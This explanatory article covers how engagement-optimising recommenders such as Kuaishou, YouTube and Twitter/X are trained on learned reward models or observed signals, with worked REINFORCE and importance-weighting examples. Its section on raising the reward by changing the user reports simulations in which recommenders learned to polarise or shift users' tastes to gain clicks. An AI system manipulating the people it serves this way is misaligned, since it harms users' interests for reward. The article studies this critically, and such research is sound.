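# Learned reward models and observed signals in recommender systems that optimise engagement

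## What is being optimised and where the reward comes from

A recommender system chooses which items from a large catalogue to show a user, such as videos in a feed, songs in a stream or products in a shop. Several large services, including the Chinese video app Kuaishou and the shopping platform Taobao, train parts of their recommenders by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that maximise its total numerical reward over time. Developers must decide what reward the program receives after each recommendation. They can use something the user did, such as the number of seconds they watched, or the output of a second model trained to predict what users do, and these two kinds of reward fail in different ways.

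Suppose a Kuaishou user opens the app and the feed plays a one-minute video about sharpening kitchen knives. Videos in this feed start automatically, so the time before the user swipes away, rather than a click, becomes an important sign of interest. (In the app's other layout, two columns of thumbnails, clicks serve as that sign.) *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li et al., 2022) provides a set of Kuaishou logs with twelve signals for each recommendation, including view time, likes, presses of a "hate" button, follows and visits to the author's profile. Most of these arrive within a minute or two. By the end of the session, the log also shows how many more videos the user watched and when they left. It takes hours or days to learn when they next open the app, and months to learn whether they remain a regular user. The log may never show whether they were glad to have watched the knife video unless somebody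 asks them.

### States, actions and the return

The standard formal description of this kind of problem is the Markov decision process. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning builds it from states, actions and rewards. The **state** is what the system has on record about the user at a given moment, such as their viewing history and the time of day. The **action** is the item or list that the system recommends. The **reward**, r, is a single number that follows the action. Strictly, the state should contain everything about the past that affects the future. No log of a person's viewing does, so recommender engineers work with an approximation.

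A **policy**, written π, is the rule that gives each item a probability of being the system's choice in a given state. It is usually a neural network. Training tries to find the policy with the highest expected **return**, the discounted sum of rewards over a session or a longer period:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E means the average over users, their varying responses and the policy's random choices. The **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed.

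For a music feed, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, use a reward of 1 for a like plus one tenth of the share of the track that the user listened to, with γ = 0.9. Suppose a user plays the first track to the end without liking it (0.1), likes the second and hears half of it (1.05), then skips the third after a fifth of its length (0.02) and leaves. The return from the first recommendation is

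0.1 + 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.9² × 0.02 = 0.1 + 0.945 + 0.0162 ≈ 1.06

If γ were 0, only the first 0.1 would count, and this track would score no better than one the user played through before closing the app.

Engineers have considerable freedom in defining actions and rewards. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a Kuaishou system whose policy outputs eight weights instead of picking videos directly. The system uses these weights to combine eight predictions (of watch time, likes, follows and so on) into one score per video, then shows the user the six highest-scoring videos. The immediate reward is the number of seconds watched plus the number of interactions with those videos. A second reward, given at the end of the session, is the time until the user returns, which training tries to shorten. The discount factor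 is 0.95, but for the return time it applies only from one session to the next. If the team had applied it at every request, a return time fifty requests away would have counted for about 8% of its value.

### Learning from an earlier system's logs

A policy could in principle learn all this by trial and error on live users, but training normally starts from logs of what an earlier system, the **logging policy**, recommended and how users responded. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, consider learning on live users impractical because an untrained policy would have to make a great many poor recommendations to real people. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, say that exploring on live users is often impossible.

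Such logs contain responses only to what the logging policy showed, which causes a distortion called **exposure bias**. If the old system hardly ever showed knife videos to people under thirty, the log contains almost no evidence of whether those people like them. Deffayet (2024) points out in the thesis *Taming the Dynamics of Recommender Systems* that an unfavourable position on the page can also make a good item look like a bad one. Deffayet adds that recommendations change the people who receive them, for instance by boring them. A log of behaviour under one policy is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under another, even for items that appear in it often.

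The direct remedy is to show some items at random. For two weeks in 2022, Kuaishou occasionally replaced a video in a user's list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling the users. Gao and colleagues collected about 1.2 million responses to random videos and about 322 million to ordinary recommendations. The random pool was a tiny fraction of the catalogue, since the ordinary part of the log alone covers about 32 million different videos. Engineers can also correct for some of the mismatch with importance weights, which divide the new policy's probability of an action by the logging policy's, but weighting cannot supply responses to items that users were never shown.

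### Two sources for the reward

Each line of the log holds a state, an item and a response, and training requires a numerical reward for each line. The reward can be the response itself, called the **observed signal**. If the user watched 45 seconds of a 60-second video, the reward is 0.75. Alternatively, the reward can be the output of a **reward model**, r̂(s, a), a trained function that predicts the signal from the state and the item. If users with similar histories watch 60% of this video on average, the reward is 0.6, regardless of how much this user actually watched. The rest of the training procedure can stay the same.

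The first option still involves some design. Raw play time favours long videos, for example, so the Kuaishou recommender described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) ranks each play time against the same user's play times on videos of similar length. A hand-written formula like this has no trained parameters, so the reward still comes from the observed signal. A system can also use both sources at once. The system in *Recommendation as Generation* (2026), which generates personalised videos, adds the user's recorded clicks, likes and purchases to the predictions of an existing ranking model and trains on the sum.

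A reward model is easy to confuse with a **value function**, which is also learned. A reward model predicts how the user will respond to one item. A value function, written Q(s, a), predicts the return, which is the reward for that item plus the discounted rewards for everything that comes after it if the system keeps following its policy. In the music example, if sessions like that one were typical, a good reward model would output about 0.1 for the first track and a good value function about 1.06.

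The usual way to fit a value function is to move its prediction for one moment towards the reward at that moment plus the discounted prediction for the next. The reward in that sum can be recorded or modelled, but the value function has to predict later rewards either way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate value functions. Among the exceptions, Matveev and colleagues train their policy on the recorded rewards, summed to the end of each session. Cai and colleagues take the more typical approach and fit two value functions to recorded behaviour, one for return time and one for immediate rewards (to which they add a bonus for unfamiliar states). A system that trains "on real feedback" may therefore still involve a good deal of learned prediction, even if it has no reward model.

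Long-term effects can enter through either predictor, but the effects differ. Deffayet and colleagues distinguish the delayed outcome of one item (whether the product turned out to be satisfactory over its whole life) from the outcome of a sequence (whether there was enough variety to keep the user from getting bored). A reward model can predict an item's delayed outcome. The outcome of a sequence belongs to the return, and even a perfect forecast of how each purchase will turn out would not capture it.

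### What a reward model can do

A single response is a noisy measurement. The same person might watch a video to the end one day and swipe it away the next because their bus has arrived. A model fitted to millions of responses outputs something closer to the average, and it also helps where most responses are zero. At Taobao, a language model picks settings for the recommendation pipeline, and each setting produces a different list of products. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways to score those lists. One is a formula that checks a list against what the user clicked, put in the cart or bought anywhere on the platform over the following two days. It gave 26.13% of the sampled settings a score of zero, and in 52.46% of requests it gave every candidate the same score, which leaves training with no basis for ranking them. With a learned reward model, the shares fell to 0.06% and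 0.00015%. These reductions don't show that the learned model's scores are accurate, since random scores would also avoid ties.

Users saw only one of the candidate lists for each request. A reward model can also score what users have not seen, and for some systems this is the main reason to have one. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's generative recommender, a model that produces an item's identifier token by token and so can propose videos that the earlier system never showed that user. There is no recorded response for such a pair of user and video. A reward model can still score it, though the score depends on what the model learned from other users and other videos.

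The OneRec reward model also merges several signals into one. Separate parts of the network learn separate objectives, and a final part combines them into a "P-Score" fitted to the individual user. The older practice is to combine signals using weights set by hand. Zou and colleagues use a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling depth and a term that grows as the time until the next visit shortens. Whoever picks those weights decides how many clicks an earlier return is worth. Learned merging still involves this decision, but part of it is made during training.

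**Retention**, whether or how often a user comes back over a later period, is hard to use directly as a reward. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that the labels are sparse, come late and are difficult to trace to any one recommendation. The team, at the image-sharing service Pinterest, looked at users who had been active on at most one day in each of the two previous weeks. Only about 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. A model that predicts such a change from current behaviour can supply a reward without waiting for the outcome. Survey responses are also sparse, since a service might ask only one user in several thousand whether a video was worth their while. A model fitted to the answers can estimate what everybody else would have said.

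### Two kinds of error

The **estimation error** of a reward model is the difference between its output and the true average of the signal it predicts, r̂(s, a) − E[r | s, a]. **Bias** is the part of the error that remains after averaging estimates from many samples. **Variance** measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next.

Suppose 20% of similar users click on a certain thumbnail. One user's record is either 0 or 1, so it is an unbiased estimate of the click rate but has high variance, and averaging many records brings the estimate close to 0.2. A model that outputs 0.25 every time engineers refit it has almost no variance but a bias of 0.05, which more logs of the same kind will not remove. Matveev and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in estimating how well a new policy would do. Estimates from a model trained on another policy's data generally have low variance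 but uncontrolled bias. Recorded rewards with importance weights are unbiased if the logging policy's probabilities are known and that policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, but their variance is often severe. Estimation errors also do more harm once a policy trains against the model, because training pushes the policy towards actions the model overrates, which is one route to reward hacking.

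**Proxy error** is the difference between what a signal rewards and what users value. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the classic illustration: a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take them even at the cost of losing the game. If v stood for what a recommendation was really worth to the user, on the same scale as the reward, the total error of a reward model would split in two:

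r̂ − v = (r̂ − E[r]) + (E[r] − v)

The first bracket is estimation error and the second is proxy error. Better models and more data reduce estimation error but not proxy error, which nobody can calculate from the log because the log does not contain v.

In an invented example, a thumbnail advertising a celebrity scandal gets clicks from 30 of every 100 users who see it. Of those 30, 24 leave annoyed within seconds and 6 are happy with the video. A thumbnail for the knife video gets clicks from 20 of every 100 users, and 18 of them are glad they watched. A click model with no estimation error would output 0.30 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so training on it would push the policy towards the scandal video, which pleases a third as many people as the knife video. Training on the recorded clicks would push the policy in the same direction, but with more noise.

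Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pinterest's data. When users clicked on many images in a day compared with their own past, they tended to use the site more regularly in the following weeks. But when they clicked on more of the images they were shown, relative to their recent habit, they tended to use it less regularly. These are correlations, and returning to Pinterest is itself a proxy for getting something out of it, so the result is a reason to distrust clicks as a reward but doesn't measure how inaccurate they are as a proxy.

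Services test how a change of reward affects users by running an **A/B test**, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of the system and compare the results. Cai and colleagues gave one group of users the new policy and another group an existing method, and tracked the difference for more than a hundred days. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the system. Gao and colleagues note that these tests take time and money, and that the worse version may drive users away. An A/B test also compares only the outcomes that someone chose to record, so if it records only clicks, a version that recommends the scandal video will still score higher.

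## Checking what an engagement signal measures

A reward model inherits the proxy error of the signal it predicts, so a team has to check the signal first, whether it plans to use a learned reward or the observed signal itself. The team needs to know what the signal misses, how often users produce it and which users do.

### Clicks, likes, watch time and return visits

People click before they have seen the item, so a click mostly measures the appeal of a thumbnail or headline. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people also click just to find out more. Milli, Belli and Hardt used three days of responses to notifications chosen by an algorithm on Twitter to try to estimate how much each behaviour reveals about whether a user values a tweet. They had no record of value, so they assumed that users never value a tweet on which they press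 "See less often", and that the chance of a user valuing a tweet is 50% before the user does anything. Using a statistical model of how the behaviours depend on one another, they then estimated the chance at 65% if the user clicked on the notification, 77% if they watched a video in the tweet and 93% if they replied.

These figures depend heavily on the model's structure. In an earlier version, a click lowered the chance to 32%. Users tend to click on a tweet before pressing "See less often", so clicks and complaints often occurred together, and a click looked like a bad sign until the team accounted for this in the model.

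Likes are more deliberate, though Milli and colleagues add that people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They are also rare. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to log a day of browsing on X (formerly Twitter). The log contained 31,536 views from 1,023 people, but only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. A reward built from these responses would be zero for about 97% of views. A reward model fitted to them would mostly reflect the tastes of people who like, repost or reply, which may differ from other people's.

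Watch time has neither problem, because every view produces some. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* uses it for this reason. But watch time includes seconds when the video was playing and nobody was looking, and someone who watches for three hours a day contributes eighteen times as many seconds as someone who watches for ten minutes. Its meaning can also change with the interface. Milli and colleagues suspect that watching a video became a weaker sign of interest once Twitter's videos began to play automatically.

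Retention measures whether a user opens the app again, which is a more deliberate choice than watching one more video. It can be recorded for every user, but it reflects everything that has happened since the last visit, including messages from friends. When Twitter users switched off all notifications, researchers could attribute the decision to the one or two notifications from the previous day, because most users received fewer than one a day. A video feed may show hundreds of items before a user's next visit, so it is harder to tell which of them influenced the return. Retention also changes very little. In a live test of OneRec-V2 on Kuaishou's main app, time spent rose by 0.47% and seven-day retention by 0.07%. Engineers often reward an earlier behaviour that predicts retention, rather than retention itself.

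### Correcting watch time for video length

Raw play time favours long videos, and engineers have proposed many ways to correct for this. *Explicit Uncertainty Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction* (2025) reviews several, and *DADF* (2026) adds another method for removing bias from watch-time predictions. The correction in OneRec-V2 is simple enough to work through by hand.

The system first sorts the videos in a user's history into buckets by their length d, in seconds:

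bucket(d) = ⌊log_β d⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the base β sets how wide the buckets are. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to d to avoid numerical problems with very short videos. If β is 2, videos of 32 to 63 seconds share bucket 5, and videos of 512 to 1,023 seconds share bucket 9. The buckets widen as videos get longer because long videos are rarer.

The system then scores a new play time by the fraction of the user's past play times in the same bucket that it equals or exceeds. Suppose a user watches 45 seconds of the one-minute knife video, and their last ten play times in bucket 5 were 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 25, 30, 38, 50 and 58 seconds. Eight of the ten are 45 seconds or less, so the score is 0.8. The same user then watches two minutes of a ten-minute video. Their play times in bucket 9 were 10, 20, 40, 60, 90, 150, 240, 280, 420 and 600 seconds. Five of those are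 120 seconds or less, so the score is 0.5, although the user spent far more time on this video. If they had watched half of the ten-minute video, the score would have been 0.8, the same as for watching three quarters of the one-minute video.

The last step turns the score into an **advantage**, a number whose sign decides whether training makes a recommendation more or less likely:

- +1 if the score is in the top quarter of the current batch of training examples and the user gave no explicit negative feedback
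- −1 if the user pressed "dislike" or something similar
- 0 otherwise

The batch can mix examples from many users, so the cut-off isn't specific to each user. If it falls at 0.75, the knife video gets +1 and the two minutes of the long video get 0.

This rule discards most of the data. A video that the user swiped away after one second gets 0, and so does one they watched for longer than 70% of comparable videos. Training therefore doesn't directly penalise skipped videos unless somebody presses "dislike". Likes, follows and comments have no effect on the reward. The standard is also relative, so about a quarter of the examples count as successes even if the old system recommended only dull videos that week. The correction adjusts only for length, so if someone stays up too late watching prank videos and regrets it in the morning, those videos will still get high scores.

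### When people watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this kind of regret by splitting the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only when system 1 has lost interest. The paper assumes, but does not test, that system 2's preferences are what the person really wants.

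Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once system 2 has had enough, the user stays for as long as system 1 wants one more item, which happens with probability p each time. The expected number of items watched, T, and the expected net benefit to the user, S, are

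T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app and both are zero.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user watches 10 items and gains 10 if the items have no impulsive pull (p = 0). At p = 0.5 they watch 11 and gain 9, and at p = 0.9 they watch 19 and gain 1. At p = 10/11 they watch 20 and gain nothing, and at any higher p they quit. If the service instead keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.95 by making the items interesting for longer, the user also watches 20 items but gains 20. Even perfect predictions of session length would therefore not distinguish these two 20-item cases.

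Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a service can vary only p, maximising engagement leaves the user with zero benefit. The same is true if more tempting items are also somewhat more valuable, but then the user's benefit may rise with engagement at first before it falls, so an increase in watch time doesn't by itself show whether the user is better off.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who try to correct the system by refusing to watch what tempts them. Suppose tempting videos hold a person for ten minutes and worthwhile ones for four. For the worthwhile ones to bring the algorithm more watch time, the person must accept fewer than 40% of the tempting ones, giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. In the model, only users who plan far enough ahead find this worth doing. Adding a button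 that takes a little effort to press, and so shows that the user means it, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan. This is an argument for including explicit dislikes in the reward, as OneRec-V2 does.

### Audits of Twitter and X

In the position paper *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that impulsive reactions have an outsized influence on training because they are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. The paper contains no new measurements, but researchers have made some in other studies by comparing what a feed selects with what its users say they want.

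Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them while collecting them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each participant both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

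The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06, and wanted to see its political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the service.

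These results suggest a proxy error, at least for politics, but they don't isolate it from other causes. Two months after the audit, Twitter's algorithm was ranking tweets by predictions of ten kinds of engagement, and poor predictions could explain part of the gap. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit covered only the top of the feed at one point in time.

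In the newer and broader audit, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring or independence, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They ranked the values by importance to each user and compared that ranking with others, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for the values in posts from accounts the user followed, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

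Replies may be part of the explanation. Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but their replies showed almost no such pattern (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply mainly to argue, the algorithm will show them more posts to argue with, though the researchers have not tested this causally. The finding also casts doubt on the 93% that Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated for replies, because someone who enjoys arguing may never press "See less often", even on posts that offend their beliefs.

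### Whether stated preferences or retention would be better guides

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, because answers may not predict behaviour and may depend on what respondents think the questioner wants to hear. In the Twitter audit, stated preferences were also biased against the other political side. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards that side stayed about as common as in the algorithm's selection. People may have had few polite tweets from the other side to prefer, since they had only about twenty to choose from and half of those were picked for engagement. Still, a reward based on surveys could give people a more pleasant feed that challenges them less.

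Another reply is that services already have a reason to care about more than the next click. They test how changes to their algorithms affect retention, and a feed that makes people miserable should eventually drive them away. For this reason, Milli and colleagues predicted before their study that the algorithm's tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Anger rose the most, by 0.27 standard deviations.

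The model of impulsive users suggests why retention might be a weak check. In the example above, the user keeps coming back while their benefit falls from 10 to almost nothing, and quits only when it drops below zero. A return visit shows that the user expects to gain something, but not how much. Real users differ, so some would leave earlier and retention would fall gradually. This would give a service more warning than the model implies. Retention and stated preferences also sometimes agree. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who concluded that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention.

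### Raising the reward by changing the user

Training for the long term introduces a further problem: a recommendation also earns credit for making the user easier to please later.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation of this. A recommender picks 30 political posts for a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the recommender shows a partisan user a post from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Always showing this user left-wing posts would yield 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the limit, showing those first and then left-wing posts would yield about 8 ×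 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

A standard algorithm trained on five such users learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views and the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing posts, even though these got few clicks. It then gained clicks from the polarisation it had caused. It did something similar with every user except the centrist.

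*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to be offered. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them more profitable. The team compared a policy trained for the next response with one trained for the long term. They scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

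| Policy trained for | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term total of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but the users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the other two scores to the reward removed most of this effect and reduced engagement by about 30%.

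A real service can't observe users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also estimated them with a model fitted to simulated logs. The model ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the harmful policy's score under users' initial tastes, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

Both simulations show that ordinary training methods will find a way to change users if one exists and increases the reward. They can't show how often such a way exists with real people, or how much it increases the reward, because the researchers built the opportunity in. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which long-term training would act on the incentive to change users. The evidence from real feeds is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political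 sides.

Training on recorded behaviour does not prevent this problem, since the polarised user's clicks are genuine. A reward model could in principle do better. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a proposal to model a user's tastes at the start and reward recommendations by how well they suit those tastes, whatever the user clicks on later. Changing the user would then not increase the policy's reward. But if the user developed an interest in politics on their own, the system would keep recommending items that suited their old tastes. Updating the model from their clicks would fix that, but it would also restore the incentive to change the user.

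## Training the policy on observed signals

Once a team has chosen a signal, it can train the policy on users' recorded responses without fitting a reward model. The classic method is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Roughly speaking, REINFORCE makes each recommendation more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it.

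### Deriving the REINFORCE gradient

Take a single recommendation first. A network with parameters θ gives each item a the probability π(a|s) in state s. If r(s, a) is the average response to that item, the policy's expected reward is

J = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a)

Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so

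∇J = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) r(s, a)

This sum runs over every item in the catalogue, but the user responded to only one of them. The log-derivative trick gets around this. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇log π = ∇π/π, which means that ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) = E[ r ∇log π(a|s) ]

The right-hand side is an average over items that the policy chooses. The system can therefore estimate the gradient without a model of how users decide what to click. It draws one item from the policy, shows it, records the response r and multiplies r by ∇log π, which it can calculate exactly. One such product is a very noisy estimate of the gradient, but it is unbiased, so the average over many recommendations approaches the true gradient.

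The same argument works for a whole session. The probability of a session is a long product of the policy's probabilities and the probabilities of the user's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the user drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. Rewards from before a recommendation drop out too, since it can't have affected them. That leaves

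∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ], where Rₜ is the return from step t onwards

In the music session described earlier, the first track earned a reward of 0.1, but its R is 1.06 because the user liked the next track. REINFORCE credits the first track with that like whether or not the track contributed to it. Undeserved credit of this kind averages out over many sessions, but slowly. For this reason, Zou and colleagues object to methods based on whole recorded returns, especially when a service has billions of candidate items.

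Williams also showed that engineers can subtract a baseline b from the reward without biasing the gradient, as long as b doesn't depend on which item the policy picked. The policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the baseline contributes nothing on average. A well-chosen baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. It also makes some rewards negative, which can cause updates to explode when training keeps lowering the probability of an already unlikely item.

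Now suppose a service has just two items. Users click on A 5% of the time and on B 8% of the time, and the policy shows each half the time, so its true value is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.065 clicks per impression. Let a single parameter θ control the choice, with π(B) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, ∇log π is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. The average REINFORCE update is then

0.5 × 0.08 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0075

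This is positive, so training shows B more often, and if it continues for long enough the policy will show almost nothing else.

### Learning from another system's log

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the policy chose the items in its own training data. Suppose instead that the clicks come from an old system that showed A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. The average update becomes

0.01 × 0.08 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ −0.024

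Training now moves towards A, the worse item, because the log contains about 62 times as many clicks on it.

The standard correction multiplies each example by its importance weight, π(a|s)/β(a|s), where π is the new policy and β is the logging policy. Item A appears in the log with probability β(A), which cancels the β(A) in the denominator of its weight, so the average is again what the new policy would have produced. Here the weights are 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 for A and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for B, and they return the average update to 0.0075.

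The same weights let engineers estimate the new policy's value before anyone uses it, by averaging weight × reward over the log:

0.99 × 0.05 × 0.505 + 0.01 × 0.08 × 50 = 0.025 + 0.040 = 0.065

The estimate is unbiased, but the variance of each impression's contribution is

0.99 × 0.05 × 0.505² + 0.01 × 0.08 × 50² − 0.065² ≈ 2.01

If the new policy gathered its own data, the variance would be 0.065 × 0.935 ≈ 0.061. The old log therefore needs about 33 times as many impressions to give an equally precise estimate. Nearly all of the variance comes from clicks on B. In 10,000 impressions, the old system shows B about 100 times and gets about 8 clicks, each of which adds 0.005 to the estimate. The true improvement over the old system's click rate of 0.050 is only 0.015, so three extra clicks by chance would make it look twice as large.

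The variance depends on how often the old system showed each item. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) show in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that an item's contribution to the variance grows without limit as its probability under the logging policy approaches zero. If the old system had shown B 10% of the time instead of 1%, the variance would have been about 0.21, and 3.5 times as many impressions would have been enough.

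When the catalogue is large, evaluating a new policy can take far fewer impressions if the logging policy concentrates on items the new policy is likely to recommend, rather than showing every item equally often. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items and a new policy that would recommend only the ten best. A thousand impressions from a logging policy that concentrated on ten items with high predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 impressions spread evenly over the catalogue. This works only if the team has a fair idea of which items its future policies will favour. Douglas and colleagues prove that even coverage is the best protection against the worst case when the team knows nothing about those policies or the rewards.

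### Capping the weights

Engineers usually limit the variance by capping the weights (also called clipping). With a cap of 10, each click on B counts 10 times instead of 50. The variance falls to about 0.09, but the expected estimate falls to 0.025 + 0.008 = 0.033. That is roughly half the true value and below the old system's 0.050, so a team that relied on this estimate would reject an improvement.

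The cap also changes what the policy learns. Once the policy shows B more than 10% of the time, B's weight stops growing, and the updates towards A and B cancel when 0.01 × 0.08 × 10 = 0.05 × π(B). The policy therefore settles at showing B 16% of the time, even with unlimited data.

| Source of the clicks | Average estimate for the 50/50 policy | Variance per impression | Share of B when training settles |
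|---|---|---|---|
| The new policy's own recommendations | 0.065 | 0.061 | 100% |
| Old log, full weights | 0.065 | 2.01 | 100% |
| Old log, weights capped at 10 | 0.033 | 0.09 | 16% |
| Old log, no weights | 0.050 | 0.048 | 1.6% |

The capped policy is still a compromise between the old system's habits and users' preferences, though a better one than training without weights.

A baseline can also reduce variance, without introducing bias. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a formula for the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient, and another for the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted estimate of a policy's value. In the two-item example, though, the best baseline would cut the variance of the estimate only from 2.01 to about 1.85, because it can't make up for the shortage of impressions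 of B.

### YouTube's top-K correction

The best-known early use of these methods in a large recommender is at YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained to pick candidates from millions of videos, which a separate model ranks. A recommendation that the user didn't click received zero reward, and the return covered rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours.

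For sessions, the exact importance weight is a product of many ratios, so it can quickly become very large. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, which introduces some bias, and capped it at e³, or about 20. In a live test, raising the cap to e⁵, or about 148, reduced the time users spent watching by 0.52%. They suggest that the policy had overfitted to a few logged recommendations that happened to earn high rewards.

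YouTube also shows many videos at once. Ordinary REINFORCE looks for the single best item, and it keeps raising that item's probability long after the item is certain to appear on the page. Chen and colleagues therefore worked with the probability that an item appears at all. If the system draws K items independently from the policy and removes duplicates, that probability is

α(a|s) = 1 − (1 − π(a|s))ᴷ

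Replacing π with α in the gradient multiplies each update by the derivative of α with respect to π, which is K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for an item that the policy almost never picks, 3.3 at a probability of 10% and 0.08 at 30%. Training therefore raises a promising item's probability quickly, then nearly stops, which leaves room for other items. The derivation assumes that the user responds to at most one item on the page and that an item's return doesn't depend on its neighbours, so the method can't reward variety.

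In a simulation with two good items (rewards of 10 and 9) and eight poor ones, the standard correction put almost all the probability on the best item. The top-K version with K = 2 split it between the two good items. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the split at roughly 60% and 40%, based on a reading of the original chart.

In live tests, adding ordinary importance weights nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the items the old system recommended most. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but the change in watch time was not statistically significant. Switching to the top-K correction with K = 16 then raised watch time by 0.85% but reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%. These gains can't be added together, because each new version supplied the training data for the next. They do show that correcting for exposure bias can make a measurable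 difference to real users, at least on the service's own metrics.

### When the logging probabilities are unknown

Importance weights need β(a|s), the old system's probability of showing the item, and many logs don't contain it. At YouTube, several recommenders contributed to the same log. Chen and colleagues didn't control all of them, and some always made the same choice in a given state. The team trained a second output of their network to predict which video the mixture of systems would show, and used its predicted probabilities as β.

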